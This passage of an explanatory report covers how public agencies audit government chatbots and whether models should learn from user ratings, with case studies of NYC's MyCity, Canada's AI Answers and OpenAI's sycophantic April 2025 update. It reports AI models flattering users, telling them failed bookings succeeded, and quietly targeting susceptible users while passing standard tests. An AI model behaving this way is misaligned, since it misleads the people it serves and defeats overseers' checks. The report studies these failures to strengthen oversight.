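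None of the research on Nav or the municipalities describes a chatbot trained this way, so the danger is a prediction based on how such training works. But people can respond to the same pressure without machine learning. Staff wrote Frida's reply to a request for a human, and they included thanks for trying the chatbot first.

An agency could instead deduct points according to the costs in the threshold formula, with 8 for a transfer and 400 for a wrong answer about earnings. The chatbot would then gain from handing over a question whenever its chance of error was above 2%. The agency should also keep the rules on restricted topics, danger and requests for a person in separate software that the training cannot change. The deduction for wrong answers only works if somebody finds them. The student who left satisfied will not report one, and no adviser saw her conversation, so the agency has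 to have experts read some of the conversations that never reached staff.

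## The case for scheduled audits of past conversations

An agency could rely mainly on scheduled audits. The chatbot would answer the public without anyone approving its answers first, and people would regularly check an audit sample, which is a set of past conversations that the agency chooses by a stated method. The agency would then correct the faults they find.

Scheduled audits are useful mainly because they can reveal an error whatever its cause. Regression tests and escalation rules only cover the questions and risks that somebody thought of in advance. In past conversations, staff may find an out-of-date page, a search that wrongly fetched the rule for the self-employed, or a pattern that the model learned in last month's training. They can also spend half an hour looking up a difficult point, because nobody is waiting for a reply. The drawback is that users have already read any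 wrong answers that staff find.

### What a random sample can show

Suppose staff at a benefits agency read a random 300 of the week's 70,000 chatbot conversations and find no serious errors, meaning wrong answers about money, deadlines or duties to report. The chatbot may still be making such errors. If a share *p* of all conversations contains one, the chance of finding none in *n* random conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 5% when *p* is 1% and *n* is 300. Staff can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. At 10,000 conversations a day, a rate just under 1% still means nearly 100 conversations with serious errors daily.

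If staff do find errors, they need a larger sample to estimate how common they are. The number of conversations to read is 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*², where *p* is the expected error rate, *d* is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. To estimate a rate of about 5% to within two percentage points, staff need to read about 456 conversations. Halving the margin to one point requires four times as many, about 1,825. The size of the service barely affects these numbers, so a national agency needs to read only slightly more conversations than a large city does.

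These figures hold only if the selection is random. If staff take the first 300 conversations on Monday morning, they will miss whatever goes wrong at weekends. It is safer for software to give every conversation a random number and for staff to read the 300 with the lowest numbers. They should not swap out the long or tedious ones, which often come from people with complicated problems.

Random sampling often misses rare faults. Suppose that in ten conversations a day, or one in 1,000, the chatbot wrongly tells a part-time student to leave out their summer wages.

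| Random conversations read | If none contains a serious error, the rate is probably below | Chance of including a fault that affects 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 26% |
| 1,200 | 0.25% | 70% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% |

With 300 conversations a week, staff take about four weeks on average to see the fault, and by then about 270 people have received the wrong advice. There is a 5% chance that staff still haven't seen it after ten weeks.

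Staff are much more likely to find the fault if they know which topic to check. All ten faulty conversations concern the earnings rule, which 200 people ask about each day, so the fault affects 5% of conversations on that topic. A random sample of 300 contains only about six conversations about earnings. If staff read 60 of them instead, they have a 95% chance of reading at least one faulty conversation in the first week, though they still have to recognise the fault.

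But staff must already suspect a problem with the earnings rule to do this. If the agency has 50 topics and staff read 60 conversations a week on each, they will read 3,000, as many as a purely random sample needs for the same odds. Sampling by topic saves work only if staff choose a few topics well. Good candidates are rules with many exceptions and rules that changed recently.

Staff also have to adjust the overall error rate when one topic makes up a larger share of the conversations they read than of the chatbot's traffic. Suppose they find three errors in 60 conversations about earnings and two in 240 about everything else. The unadjusted rate is five errors in 300, or 1.7%. But earnings conversations are only 2% of the agency's traffic, so the correct estimate is 2% of the earnings rate (5%) plus 98% of the other rate (0.8%), or about 0.9%. Without this adjustment, the agency would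 report an error rate almost twice as high as the correct estimate.

Audits also work better when the chatbot changes rarely and all users get the same version. After a staff edit or a round of batch training, the same version usually stays in use for weeks, so the whole sample tests that version. If the model changed every night, a weekly sample of 300 would contain about 43 conversations from each version, and finding no errors in 43 conversations only shows that the error rate is probably below 7%. Errors in the chatbot's memory of individual users are even harder to catch. If the chatbot wrongly remembers one student as full-time, and she has one conversation that week, the sample has a 0.4% chance of including it. Staff would do better to sample the stored notes and compare each with the conversation it came from.

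### A schedule for the benefits agency

The benefits agency needs several samples, because no single one can be used to find urgent faults, measure the error rate and check the staff who do the marking. It might use this schedule.

| When | What people read | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | Up to 40 conversations that users, advisers or software have flagged | To fix urgent faults |
| Every week | 300 random conversations, 60 on each of five high-risk topics, and 60 in each of three minority languages | To measure the error rate and find faults that affect one group |
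| Every month | The results of the last four weekly samples | To see whether the chatbot is getting better or worse |
| Every year | 500 conversations that outside auditors choose, and 200 that staff have already marked | To check the agency's own marking |
| After a new model | 300 random conversations from its first day | To find side effects on any subject |
| After a change to a source or the law | The first 60 conversations on that subject | To find answers that still follow the old rule |

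At six minutes per conversation, the daily and weekly reviews take about 106 hours a week, which is enough work for four full-time employees. The agency would need about 130 employees to approve every answer, even at one minute each.

The monthly review is needed because weekly results vary by chance. If 2% of conversations contain a serious error, a weekly sample of 300 will have six on average, but could easily have anywhere from two to 11. A manager who sees four errors one week and eight the next can't conclude that the chatbot has become worse. A monthly sample has 1,200 conversations, and chance would be unlikely to explain a rise from 24 errors one month to 48 the next.

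Sampling each language separately matters because a random sample may contain hardly any conversations in the less-used languages. In the second public trial of Canada's AI Answers, evaluators scored 94 answers in 22 languages other than English and French. This was enough to compare those languages as a group with English and French, but about four answers per language were too few to show whether the chatbot worked in any particular one.

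Extra audits are useful because a change can alter some answers and leave similar ones alone. The Straits Times reported that when America.gov stopped answering a question about the 2020 election, it still contradicted other claims by President Trump. Someone who tested only one of those other claims would have thought nothing had changed. An agency can catch such changes sooner by running its regression test every morning, even when nobody has released anything, and comparing the answers with the previous day's.

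Outside auditors should choose their own conversations and mark them before seeing the agency's marks. According to the Canadian news outlet Ricochet, Canada's Auditor General found that an $18 million Canada Revenue Agency chatbot gave incorrect or incomplete information most of the time. A weekly sample of even 20 conversations would immediately reveal such a common failure, so an agency should never have to learn of it from an auditor. The yearly audit is more useful for finding mistakes that the agency's own markers have learned to overlook.

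If the agency deletes conversations after 90 days, an auditor who arrives in December will see none of the July and August questions about summer wages unless staff have saved weekly samples with personal details removed. The auditor should choose the sampling method at the start of the year, because otherwise the agency decides what the auditor can see.

When a reviewer finds a serious error, staff need to know how many people received it. If the chatbot told a part-time student to leave out her wages, staff can search the log for other answers that drew on the same passage. They then repair the page, the chatbot's search or its instructions, add the question to the regression test, and audit the topic again. Reading 60 earnings conversations without finding an error would show only that the error rate is now below about 5%, and it was 5% before the repair. To be confident that the rate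 has fallen below 1%, staff need to read 300 conversations without finding an error. The agency collects that many on the earnings rule in a day and a half, but reading them takes 30 hours.

### Having software read first

Staff can read only a small part of the log, but an automated judge can check all of it. The judge receives each question and answer, the passages that the search fetched, and a list of faults to look for, such as a missing condition. Staff then read the conversations that it flags.

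Suppose that 100 of the day's 10,000 conversations contain a serious error, and that the judge flags 80 of these and 5% of the others. It will raise 575 flags, and about one in seven will be a real error. Reading them all would take 57 hours a day. If staff have time for 40, they will find five or six errors, whereas 40 random conversations would typically contain at most one. The judge is clearly useful for deciding what to read first. It would be more useful if it ranked its flags by likely harm, so that a wrong deadline came before a clumsy sentence.

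The danger is in the conversations the judge doesn't flag. If the chatbot and the judge read the same out-of-date page, the judge will pass an answer that repeats the old limit. It may also share the chatbot's weaknesses if both use the same language model. And if it treats a user's thanks as evidence of a good answer, it will pass the conversation with the misinformed part-time student. Staff who read only flagged conversations would never see these errors. Their figures would even improve if the judge became more lenient, because it would flag fewer conversations.

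Staff therefore have to draw the weekly random sample from all conversations, whether or not the judge has flagged them, to estimate how many serious errors the judge misses. Of the 1,200 random conversations that staff read in a month, about 1,130 will have no flag. If the judge misses 20 errors a day, as the agency hopes, staff should find two or three among those 1,130. If they find six, the judge is probably missing about 50 a day and catching closer to 60% of serious errors than 80%. Six is a small number, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 20 to 110 a day, but finding six would still be reason enough to stop reporting the judge's scores as the chatbot's accuracy.

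### How New York reviewed MyCity

New York City reviewed its MyCity chatbot every week, but the city and its auditors disagreed on how often it was wrong. The city's Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI) launched the chatbot in September 2023 to answer business owners' questions. It ran on Microsoft's AI service and drew on official web pages. In March 2025, OTI added material from 311, the city's general information service. OTI updated the sources and adjusted the chatbot's behaviour after its reviews, so any learning from conversations went through people. Neither OTI nor the auditors described training the model on users' messages.

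The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence It's Encouraging Illegal Behavior* describes serious faults that journalists found in March 2024. They asked the chatbot whether employers could take workers' tips, whether shops could refuse cash and whether landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, and it answered yes each time. Employers may not take tips, city law requires shops to take cash, and landlords may refuse vouchers only in rare circumstances. After the journalists published their findings, a tenants' lawyer asked whether people could withhold rent if their landlord didn't make repairs, and the chatbot said no. When the journalists asked the same question twice in the same words, both answers were very different from the one the lawyer received.

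Mayor Eric Adams said the city had given "the whole story" to the team to fix. The city also put a stronger warning on the chatbot's page not to treat its responses as professional advice. When a journalist asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it said yes. Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law* that the city left the chatbot online. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called this "reckless and irresponsible", according to NYU Tandon's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*.

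The journalists chose their questions, so their results could not show how often the chatbot was wrong. The same is true of later press tests. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder put 37 questions to the new federal chatbot and found both right and wrong answers. Even if the questions had been a random sample of users' questions and every answer had been right, the test would only have shown an error rate below about 8%. But one confirmed answer telling employers that they may take workers' tips is enough reason for a city to stop its chatbot from saying so, even if the city does not know the error rate.

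By 2025, OTI was reviewing the chatbot's responses weekly. The Comptroller, the city's chief financial officer, then audited the whole MyCity project and published the *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* on 30 December 2025, 27 months after the chatbot's launch.

OTI and the New York City Comptroller disagreed about how to interpret user ratings. In July and August 2025, users asked more than 2,200 questions, and 70 people clicked a thumb up or a thumb down, 50 of them negative. OTI told the auditors that negative feedback was around 2.25% of all responses, or roughly 50 out of 2,200. The Comptroller objected that this treats everyone who didn't give a rating as satisfied, and put the figure at 71%, or 50 of the 70 ratings. The objection is right, but 71% is no better as an estimate of how many answers were bad, because people who rate answers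 are unlikely to be typical of those who don't.

A small audit could have settled the matter. Because there were only about 2,200 questions, experts could have marked a random 380 and estimated an error rate of 5% to within two points. At two minutes per question, this would have taken less than 13 hours. If the true rate had been 10%, the margin would have been a little under three points, still narrow enough to distinguish it from 5%.

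The two sides also disagreed about accuracy. OTI claimed that over 95% of the chatbot's responses were accurate, and elsewhere in its reply gave a range of 95% to 99%. The New York City Comptroller found that OTI had divided by the number of prompts in its record instead of the number of questions users had asked. When calculated from the number of questions asked, accuracy in August 2025 was between 84.8% and 92.7%. OTI's rate also left out responses it had labelled as having "room for improvement".

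A chatbot's measured accuracy can depend heavily on how an audit counts questions missing from the record. Suppose users ask 100 questions, the record contains 92 of them, and 88 of the recorded answers are accurate. Accuracy is 96% if the audit counts only recorded questions, but 88% if it counts the eight missing ones as failures. Some of those eight may have had good answers, while others may be missing because something went wrong. An agency should report the number of missing questions separately and find out what happened to them.

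The weekly reports also missed inconsistent answers. When the auditors asked the chatbot whether a restaurant could put its rubbish five feet from its property line, it replied that it had no information on that. When they asked again, it gave a detailed answer. Small differences in wording also affected the answers. The chatbot gave no useful reply to "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old", but answered in detail when the auditors wrote "5 year old kid". Even "nyc" in place of "NYC" could change the result. The New York City Comptroller warned that this sensitivity to wording may put people with learning disabilities or limited English at a disadvantage.

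The August report provided to the auditors recorded no inconsistent responses. The Comptroller's account is a little unclear here, since it also lists inconsistent or inaccurate responses among the problems OTI had identified in July and August. But a weekly review could easily miss inconsistency, because a person who reads one conversation at a time sees either an answer or a refusal and can't tell whether the chatbot would have responded differently a minute later. To find inconsistency, staff have to repeat questions. If the chatbot refuses a question 30% of the time, asking it five times has an 83% chance of producing both an answer and a refusal. The benefits agency could automatically repeat the questions in its weekly sample and add versions with spelling mistakes.

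OTI's reviews found some faults. In one analysis of 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered, OTI found that it had not answered 23 about government services and programmes. Five of these were about childcare, and others were about who the mayor was. OTI said it had fixed some of the problems, but the auditors still got inconsistent answers when they tested the chatbot.

When the New York City Comptroller recommended structured tests to look for further faults, OTI disagreed. It said it already ran such tests and gave the auditors a one-page summary of one from 2023. It also complained that the auditors had relied on isolated examples that did not reflect overall performance. This is a fair point about error rates, and the Comptroller acknowledged that the audit's test results could not be projected to all of the chatbot's answers. But it doesn't excuse the faults, and OTI's own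 accuracy figures were unreliable for a different reason.

In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* reports that a member of his transition team had seen the press coverage and suggested the chatbot as a possible saving. By 4 February, about five weeks after the audit and 22 months after the first press tests, the city had taken it down and written on its page that the "beta test has ended". Neither the weekly reviews nor the wrong answers had led the previous administration to switch it off, so an audit schedule needs a rule, agreed in advance, for which results require closing a topic or the whole service.

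### How Canada's experts correct AI Answers

The Canadian government had experts check a much larger share of what its chatbot, AI Answers, told the public. The figures for the chatbot's first three trials come from the government.

| | Trial 1, June–July 2025 | Trial 2, October–November 2025 | Trial 3, December 2025–January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,763 | 2,866 | 3,222 |
| Questions evaluated | 800, or 13% | 994 | 1,155 |
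| Accuracy | 94% | 95% | 96.7% |
| Positive user feedback | 88% | 77% | 65% |

The two figures for the first trial conflict, because 13% of 1,763 is only about 230. The smaller number is probably right, since it brings the total to 30% of the 7,851 questions, which matches the government's overall figure. That total includes 174 evaluations by software in the third trial, so people evaluated about 28% of the questions.

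If the evaluated questions were a random sample, the margin of error would be three points for the first trial, with 230 questions, and about 1.4 points for the second, with 994. The rise from 94% to 95% between those trials may therefore be chance. The later rise to 96.7% is harder to attribute to chance, but the questions had also changed. The team invited people from sign-in pages in the first trial, whereas in the third it invited most of them from pages on subjects such as employment insurance, public service pensions and measles. Partner departments evaluated at least a quarter of the questions about their own content, and the government does not explain how they chose which ones.

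Positive feedback fell from 88% to 65% while measured accuracy rose, so a team that judged the chatbot by its ratings alone would have thought it was getting worse. The Government of Canada (2026) advises departments to judge such services by the accuracy of their answers and by how many users say their problem was solved, not by how many people use them.

The trials differ from New York's reviews mainly in who marks the answers. OTI ran the New York chatbot and wrote the reports on it, whereas the Canadian team asks the departments responsible for each subject to do the marking. In a random sample of 300 questions from the second trial, more than 100 would have been about immigration, and many of the 60 institutions whose pages the chatbot used would have had one or two at most. A central team would know little about some of those subjects. FWD50 contrasts the Canadian arrangement with audits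 that agencies "bolt on" after launch, and argues that one team cannot reliably cover more than 200 federal institutions. This is a good argument for spreading the marking among experts, but they still need a regular schedule that sets how many answers they read and when.

The experts' work changes later answers. The team calls an answer "golden" if it is fully correct and useful. Golden answers are the stored answers from the CSPS presentation, which the model receives when it writes new ones. The share of golden answers rose from 66% in the first trial to 80.5% in the second.

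If an answer is wrong, the team or the department can change the instructions. The developers' *React app for learning and ux research for gen AI applications* describes an early prototype that stored users' questions, the answers and the experts' feedback in a database. Each department could also have its own file of example situations and updates, which the software loaded when a question concerned that department. The current version works similarly. A diagram in the Government of Canada's *Canada.ca AI Answers wasn't built in a day* (2026) shows expert evaluations leading back both to the material that the model reads and to the small programs that handle each step of an answer.

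Experts can also correct the government page itself. AI Answers downloads the relevant pages when it answers a question, so the next user can benefit once a department rewrites a page. If the department corrected only the chatbot, the mistake would remain on its website for everyone else. None of these corrections changes the model's weights, and staff can look up what they altered.

The evaluations also help with automated screening. The 174 automatic evaluations in the third trial covered similar answers to similar questions, so experts don't have to mark the same thing repeatedly. The Government of Canada reports that this scoring has improved, but doesn't report how often it agrees with the experts. The method would need particular care at the benefits agency. "You can leave out your summer wages if you study full-time" is very similar to the same sentence without its last four words.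 If software copied an expert's passing mark from the full sentence to the shortened one, it would approve the mistake that the audit was meant to find.

For tests before release, departments can also use the comments that people leave on government pages. The Government of Canada's *Iterative design for AI help applications* reports up to 4,000 of these every weekday and recommends turning them into sets of test questions. Some come from people who have never opened the chatbot, so an audit of its log would miss their questions.

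The benefits agency could not afford the staff to read 30% of its conversations, which would be 3,000 a day, or 300 hours of work at six minutes each. But it can measure its error rate by reading a smaller share. It could keep to its weekly schedule and still send each error it finds to the expert who knows the rule.

Scheduled audits would have to cover the golden answers as well as the conversations. When the earnings limit changes in April, staff will update the official page, but a golden answer from the previous September will still contain the old limit. If the model receives both, it may repeat the old one. Each golden answer needs a link to the rule it depends on, so that staff can find and recheck every affected answer on the day the rule changes.

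## Are users' reactions safe to learn from?

How closely staff need to review what a chatbot learns depends on how reliably users' reactions indicate whether its answers are correct. If nearly every answer that got a thumbs up were correct, the invented benefits agency could let its software learn from ratings and have staff check the results occasionally. If wrong answers often get a thumbs up, someone who knows the rules has to check each lesson before the chatbot uses it. An agency that can't do those checks should not let its chatbot learn from ratings.

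User feedback means users' ratings, comments and other reactions to answers. Some of it concerns things that users know well. A student who asks about her summer wages can tell whether the answer was clear and whether it was about wages or strayed into student loans. She usually can't tell whether it was legally correct, since that is what she came to find out. If she writes, "I'm part-time, so I don't have to report it," the agency should believe that she is part-time and check whether that exempts her from reporting.

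### Satisfaction and correctness

In the experiments in *Objection Overruled!* (2024), people who didn't know the source of legal advice were more willing to act on it when it came from a language model than when it came from lawyers. The model's advice might have been just as good, so this alone doesn't show that they chose badly. But the legal experts in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) found problems with chatbots' advice in every area they examined. The advice left out options and risks, described procedures wrongly or misstated the law. Neither study shows that people prefer wrong advice to right advice, but together they are a reason not to treat a user's confidence as evidence that an answer is correct.

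Length can mislead people too. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) tended to assume that longer chatbot answers were better, and in one case only one of them thought an answer was out of date. Most claimants would probably not notice an old earnings limit in a long, well-organised answer.

Some users do catch mistakes. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked 12 chatbot responses that contained factual claims and found errors in nine. In two cases, the user had picked the option with the most mistakes. But another user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the chatbot until it made something up. Someone else dismissed correct answers about COVID vaccines as propaganda. These are only a few conversations, but they show why a thumbs down can mean that either the chatbot or the user is wrong.

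The British government's pilots suggest that users' satisfaction can change independently of a chatbot's accuracy. When the Government Digital Service surveyed 157 people who had tried the first version of GOV.UK Chat, nearly 70% found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied. In the 2025 app pilot, the figures were 73% and 64%, although measured accuracy had risen to 90%. The later survey had only 45 responses and a margin of error of about 14 points, so satisfaction may have risen even though the figures don't show it. But satisfaction also depends on more than accuracy, since the Government Digital Service found that people were more satisfied when it simulated faster answers.

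In the first pilot, some users dismissed the risk of mistakes because they trusted GOV.UK. People who trust a chatbot's source will give good ratings to its wrong answers as well as its right ones.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is the best-documented case of a company giving users' ratings too much influence. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how it happened. To update GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, the company had it write replies, scored them with several "reward signals", and adjusted the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Among other things, the signals measured whether a reply was correct and safe, and whether users liked it.

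The April update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed the use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter people or agree with them when it should not.

The new version did well in most of the tests before release. It got good results on prepared questions, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly reported. None of the release tests measured sycophancy either. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' unease and released the new version.

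The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Staff watched the early reactions for two days and by Sunday 27 April could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the harm. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

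The trial with real users could not have caught the fault, because it measured roughly what the new training signal had rewarded. The benefits agency would make the same mistake if it trained its chatbot on ratings and then approved the new version because its ratings had gone up. At least one release test has to be independent of what users like, such as having experts check the answers against the rules.

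The approver also needs to test whether the chatbot gives in to users who insist on a wrong answer. A tester could pose as a part-time student, ask about summer wages, get the correct answer, and then wrongly insist three times that part-time students are exempt. If the chatbot gives in, the approver should reject the update, however popular it is.

Testers need the power to delay a release before they can prove what is wrong. OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the evidence is a tester's impression and the figures look good. An agency could write a similar rule into its release procedure. It should also test all the changes in an update together, and prepare a change to the chatbot's instructions that staff can apply within minutes while a full rollback is under way.

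The agency should not expect to notice a fault as quickly as OpenAI did. OpenAI noticed quickly because its fault, flattery, is easy to see and ChatGPT had a huge number of users. A false statement about the earnings rule looks just like a true one, and a student who is pleased with it won't complain within a few days.

OpenAI did not publish a test that removed only the ratings, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the damage they caused. Later research suggests that sycophancy has other causes too. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of open models after each stage of training. Before learning from comparisons of better and worse replies, the models already scored at least 92% as high for sycophancy as they did afterwards. Learning from the comparisons raised the score in only four of nine tests, by 4.2 percentage points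 on average. The comparisons came from prepared datasets, not from ratings by a chatbot's own users, so the result doesn't show that live ratings are harmless. But it does mean that an agency can refuse to train on users' reactions and still have a chatbot that agrees too readily.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for the same tendency in three large collections of human judgements. On average, people only slightly preferred the more agreeable reply, and often the user was right and deserved agreement. But the results depended on who was judging. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, visitors to a public website that compares chatbots chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 23.4 percentage points. In a project that recruited people from five countries to study differences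 in values, participants chose the less agreeable reply more often, by 2.3 points. A model may therefore learn something different from the ratings of a government website's visitors than from those of a carefully chosen panel.

### Training that finds the users who can be misled

An earlier experiment shows how much worse the problem could get if a model learns from ratings repeatedly. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with a small model already trained to behave safely. Other models played the users and rated its replies. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, then let it talk to more simulated users. They prepared about 128,000 opening situations in four settings: therapy-like conversations, travel bookings, advice about risky choices,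 and politics.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking setting, the model used a tool that returned an error the user could not see. Users gave bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, and training made it more likely to tell them that the booking had succeeded. This setting is the closest to public services. Once America.gov handles renewals, as planned, a person who doesn't know that their renewal failed may well give the chatbot a thumbs up.

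In the therapy setting, the researchers also made only 2% of users susceptible, meaning they would reward the model for encouraging a harmful habit. The model learned to recognise these users from their background details and encourage their habits, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference from the original model. At the benefits agency, 2% would be 200 conversations a day, and a regression test of typical questions might include none like them.

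Williams and colleagues then tried two remedies. They mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data, which helped little even when these made up 75% of the data. They also had another model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model being trained stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and unexpectedly began to discourage people from booking at all. The filter often missed these attempts, such as asking whether people really wanted to travel in such weather.

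The experiment shows what effects this kind of training can have, but not how often the same effects would occur with real people. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and they acknowledge that some of the situations were unrealistic. The models are also old now, although larger ones from the same period gave similar results.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which participants rated a sycophantic model's replies higher and trusted the model more, although it made them less willing to repair a conflict with another person. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, had rated. Conversations that their software flagged as possibly distorting a person's beliefs, values or actions received a higher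 share of thumbs up than the average conversation.

The ratings also depended on whether people noticed the harm. The share of thumbs up was above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on the chatbot's advice or moral judgements in ways they seemed to regret. A part-time student who wrongly believes she has nothing to report is like the first group, at least until the agency asks her to repay the money.

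Sharma and colleagues tested a scoring model of the kind that companies use to train chatbots, but they did not train a chatbot on these ratings. Anthropic had built the model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. When the researchers used it to choose among Claude's replies, the share of harmful ones changed little. This suggests that combining ratings with other standards can make them less dangerous, but not that it can make them safe. The sample also included only people who had chosen to give a rating, and nobody knows how they would have rated a better reply.

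Users may also give false ratings on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that an ordinary user's ratings could plant false facts in small test models.

### When feedback helps

There is also good evidence that users' remarks can help a model correct itself, which researchers had doubted. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) searched chat logs for complaints, corrections and rephrased questions, and used them to write better replies. Training a model on these replies improved its results on short test questions but not on long, complex ones. They also found that some users praised a chatbot for helping with requests it should have refused.

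In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) suspected that the fault lay in how researchers measured improvement. They took 500 difficult questions, mostly about programming and mathematics, with good answers from a strong model. Software then made four faulty versions of each answer, 2,000 in total. In one it reversed a cause and its effect, in another it left out a crucial detail, in the third it named the wrong thing, and in the fourth it inverted a condition. It also wrote what a user might say to correct each error.

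A larger and a smaller model each revised every faulty answer twice, once with the user's remark and once without it. An automated judge with instructions for fixing each error checked the revisions. The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 complaints from real conversations.

| Problems fixed | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 49.2% | 80.8% |
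| Real complaints, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

More detailed feedback helped more. The larger model fixed 89.7% of the planted errors when the remark said only that the answer was wrong, which is about as much as a thumbs-down conveys, and 92.8% when it said what was wrong but not how to fix it. A comment box is therefore likely to be more useful to an agency than thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

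The researchers then selected the cases where the larger model had fixed the problem only when given feedback. They showed both revisions to an automated judge, which should have chosen the corrected one every time. It did so in 54.6% of the cases with planted errors and 34% of those with real complaints. It seemed to score improvements in style above corrections of substance. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that earlier studies underestimated feedback because they relied on automated scoring. An agency that used an automated judge to approve its updates could reject good corrections for the same reason.

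This is strong evidence that a model can use a correct remark, but much weaker evidence that users' remarks are correct. The feedback on the planted errors was always right because the software that wrote it had information identifying the error. For the real complaints, the researchers measured whether the revision did what the user wanted. So if a part-time student objects that she doesn't have to report her wages, a chatbot that changes a correct answer to agree with her would count as a success. The researchers also had the models revise single answers rather than training them, though they expect the results to carry over to training.

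For the benefits agency, the experiment is a reason to give the drafting software a user's remark once an expert has confirmed it.

### Who gives feedback

Few people rate answers. Users of a chatbot for programmers, described in *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), gave a thumbs up or down in about 2% of conversations. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports votes on 2.5% of the comments that an AI tool made on research papers, and New York's MyCity chatbot received ratings on about 3% of questions. Surveys get a slightly higher response rate. The Government Digital Service analysed 576 survey responses from a web pilot with 10,136 users, or just under 6%.

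The low response rate matters more because very pleased and very annoyed users are more likely than others to rate an answer. If 9,000 of the benefits agency's 10,000 daily users are satisfied and 1% of them click a thumb up, while 10% of the 1,000 dissatisfied users click a thumb down, the agency receives 90 positive ratings and 100 negative ones. Only 47% of the ratings are positive, even though 90% of users are satisfied.

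In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) simulated this problem with different degrees of bias and found that the average rating was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their statistical correction reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points, but only when they gave it rough figures for how often thumbs up arrive and how far thumbs down outnumber them. Versions without these figures were wrong by 22 to 33 points. The benefits agency could avoid much of this guesswork by asking 500 randomly chosen users for a rating and following up with those who don't reply. Even a perfect correction would show only how many users were satisfied, including the part-time student who was misinformed.

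Some groups may also complain less than others. *Equity in 311 Reporting* (2017) compared New York buildings in similar physical condition and found that people in some neighbourhoods complained to the city more about heating and hot water than people in others. Neighbourhoods with more complaints than expected had higher incomes and rents and better-educated residents. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) adds that unequal reporting can affect how quickly a city fixes problems, even if the city treats every report alike.

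Neither study involved chatbot ratings, but the same problem could occur with them. If staff improve the answers that attract the most complaints, a claimant who reads English poorly and never gives feedback will wait longest for a correction. Software that learns directly from the ratings will adapt to the preferences of the people who submit them.

### Three safeguards

Agencies can limit how many of each person's ratings count, use ratings only to find problems, or have experts label the examples the model learns from.

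| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on ratings per user | One person rating the same false answer hundreds of times | Organised groups, people with several accounts, and mistakes that many honest users share |
| Ratings find problems but don't set answers | Any rating changing an answer by itself | Wrong answers that nobody complains about |
| Expert labels | Training on answers that break the rules | Experts' own mistakes, and subjects that nobody chose to label |

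Limiting ratings per user takes little work, but the agency has to recognise people to count their ratings, which is much easier in an app where they sign in than on a website where they are anonymous. The limit also does not solve the most likely problem, that thousands of people sincerely approve of a wrong answer.

Using ratings only to find problems gives much better protection. The Government Digital Service does roughly this with GOV.UK Chat, where its experts read the logs to find faults. During the web pilot, it scored 1,084 questions and answers itself and surveyed users separately. If 2% of the benefits agency's users rated a conversation and half the ratings were negative, staff would have 100 complaints a day to read, which would take ten hours at six minutes each. They would still need to read a random sample of conversations to find wrong answers that users liked.

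Expert labels are the most expensive safeguard, but an agency needs them if it wants to train a model on conversations about people's rights or duties. An agency that uses an automated judge for labelling should have it check the answer against the rule, and not reward the answer for sounding kind. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy, and it wrongly agreed with users about three percentage points more often than models trained with judges that played those values down.

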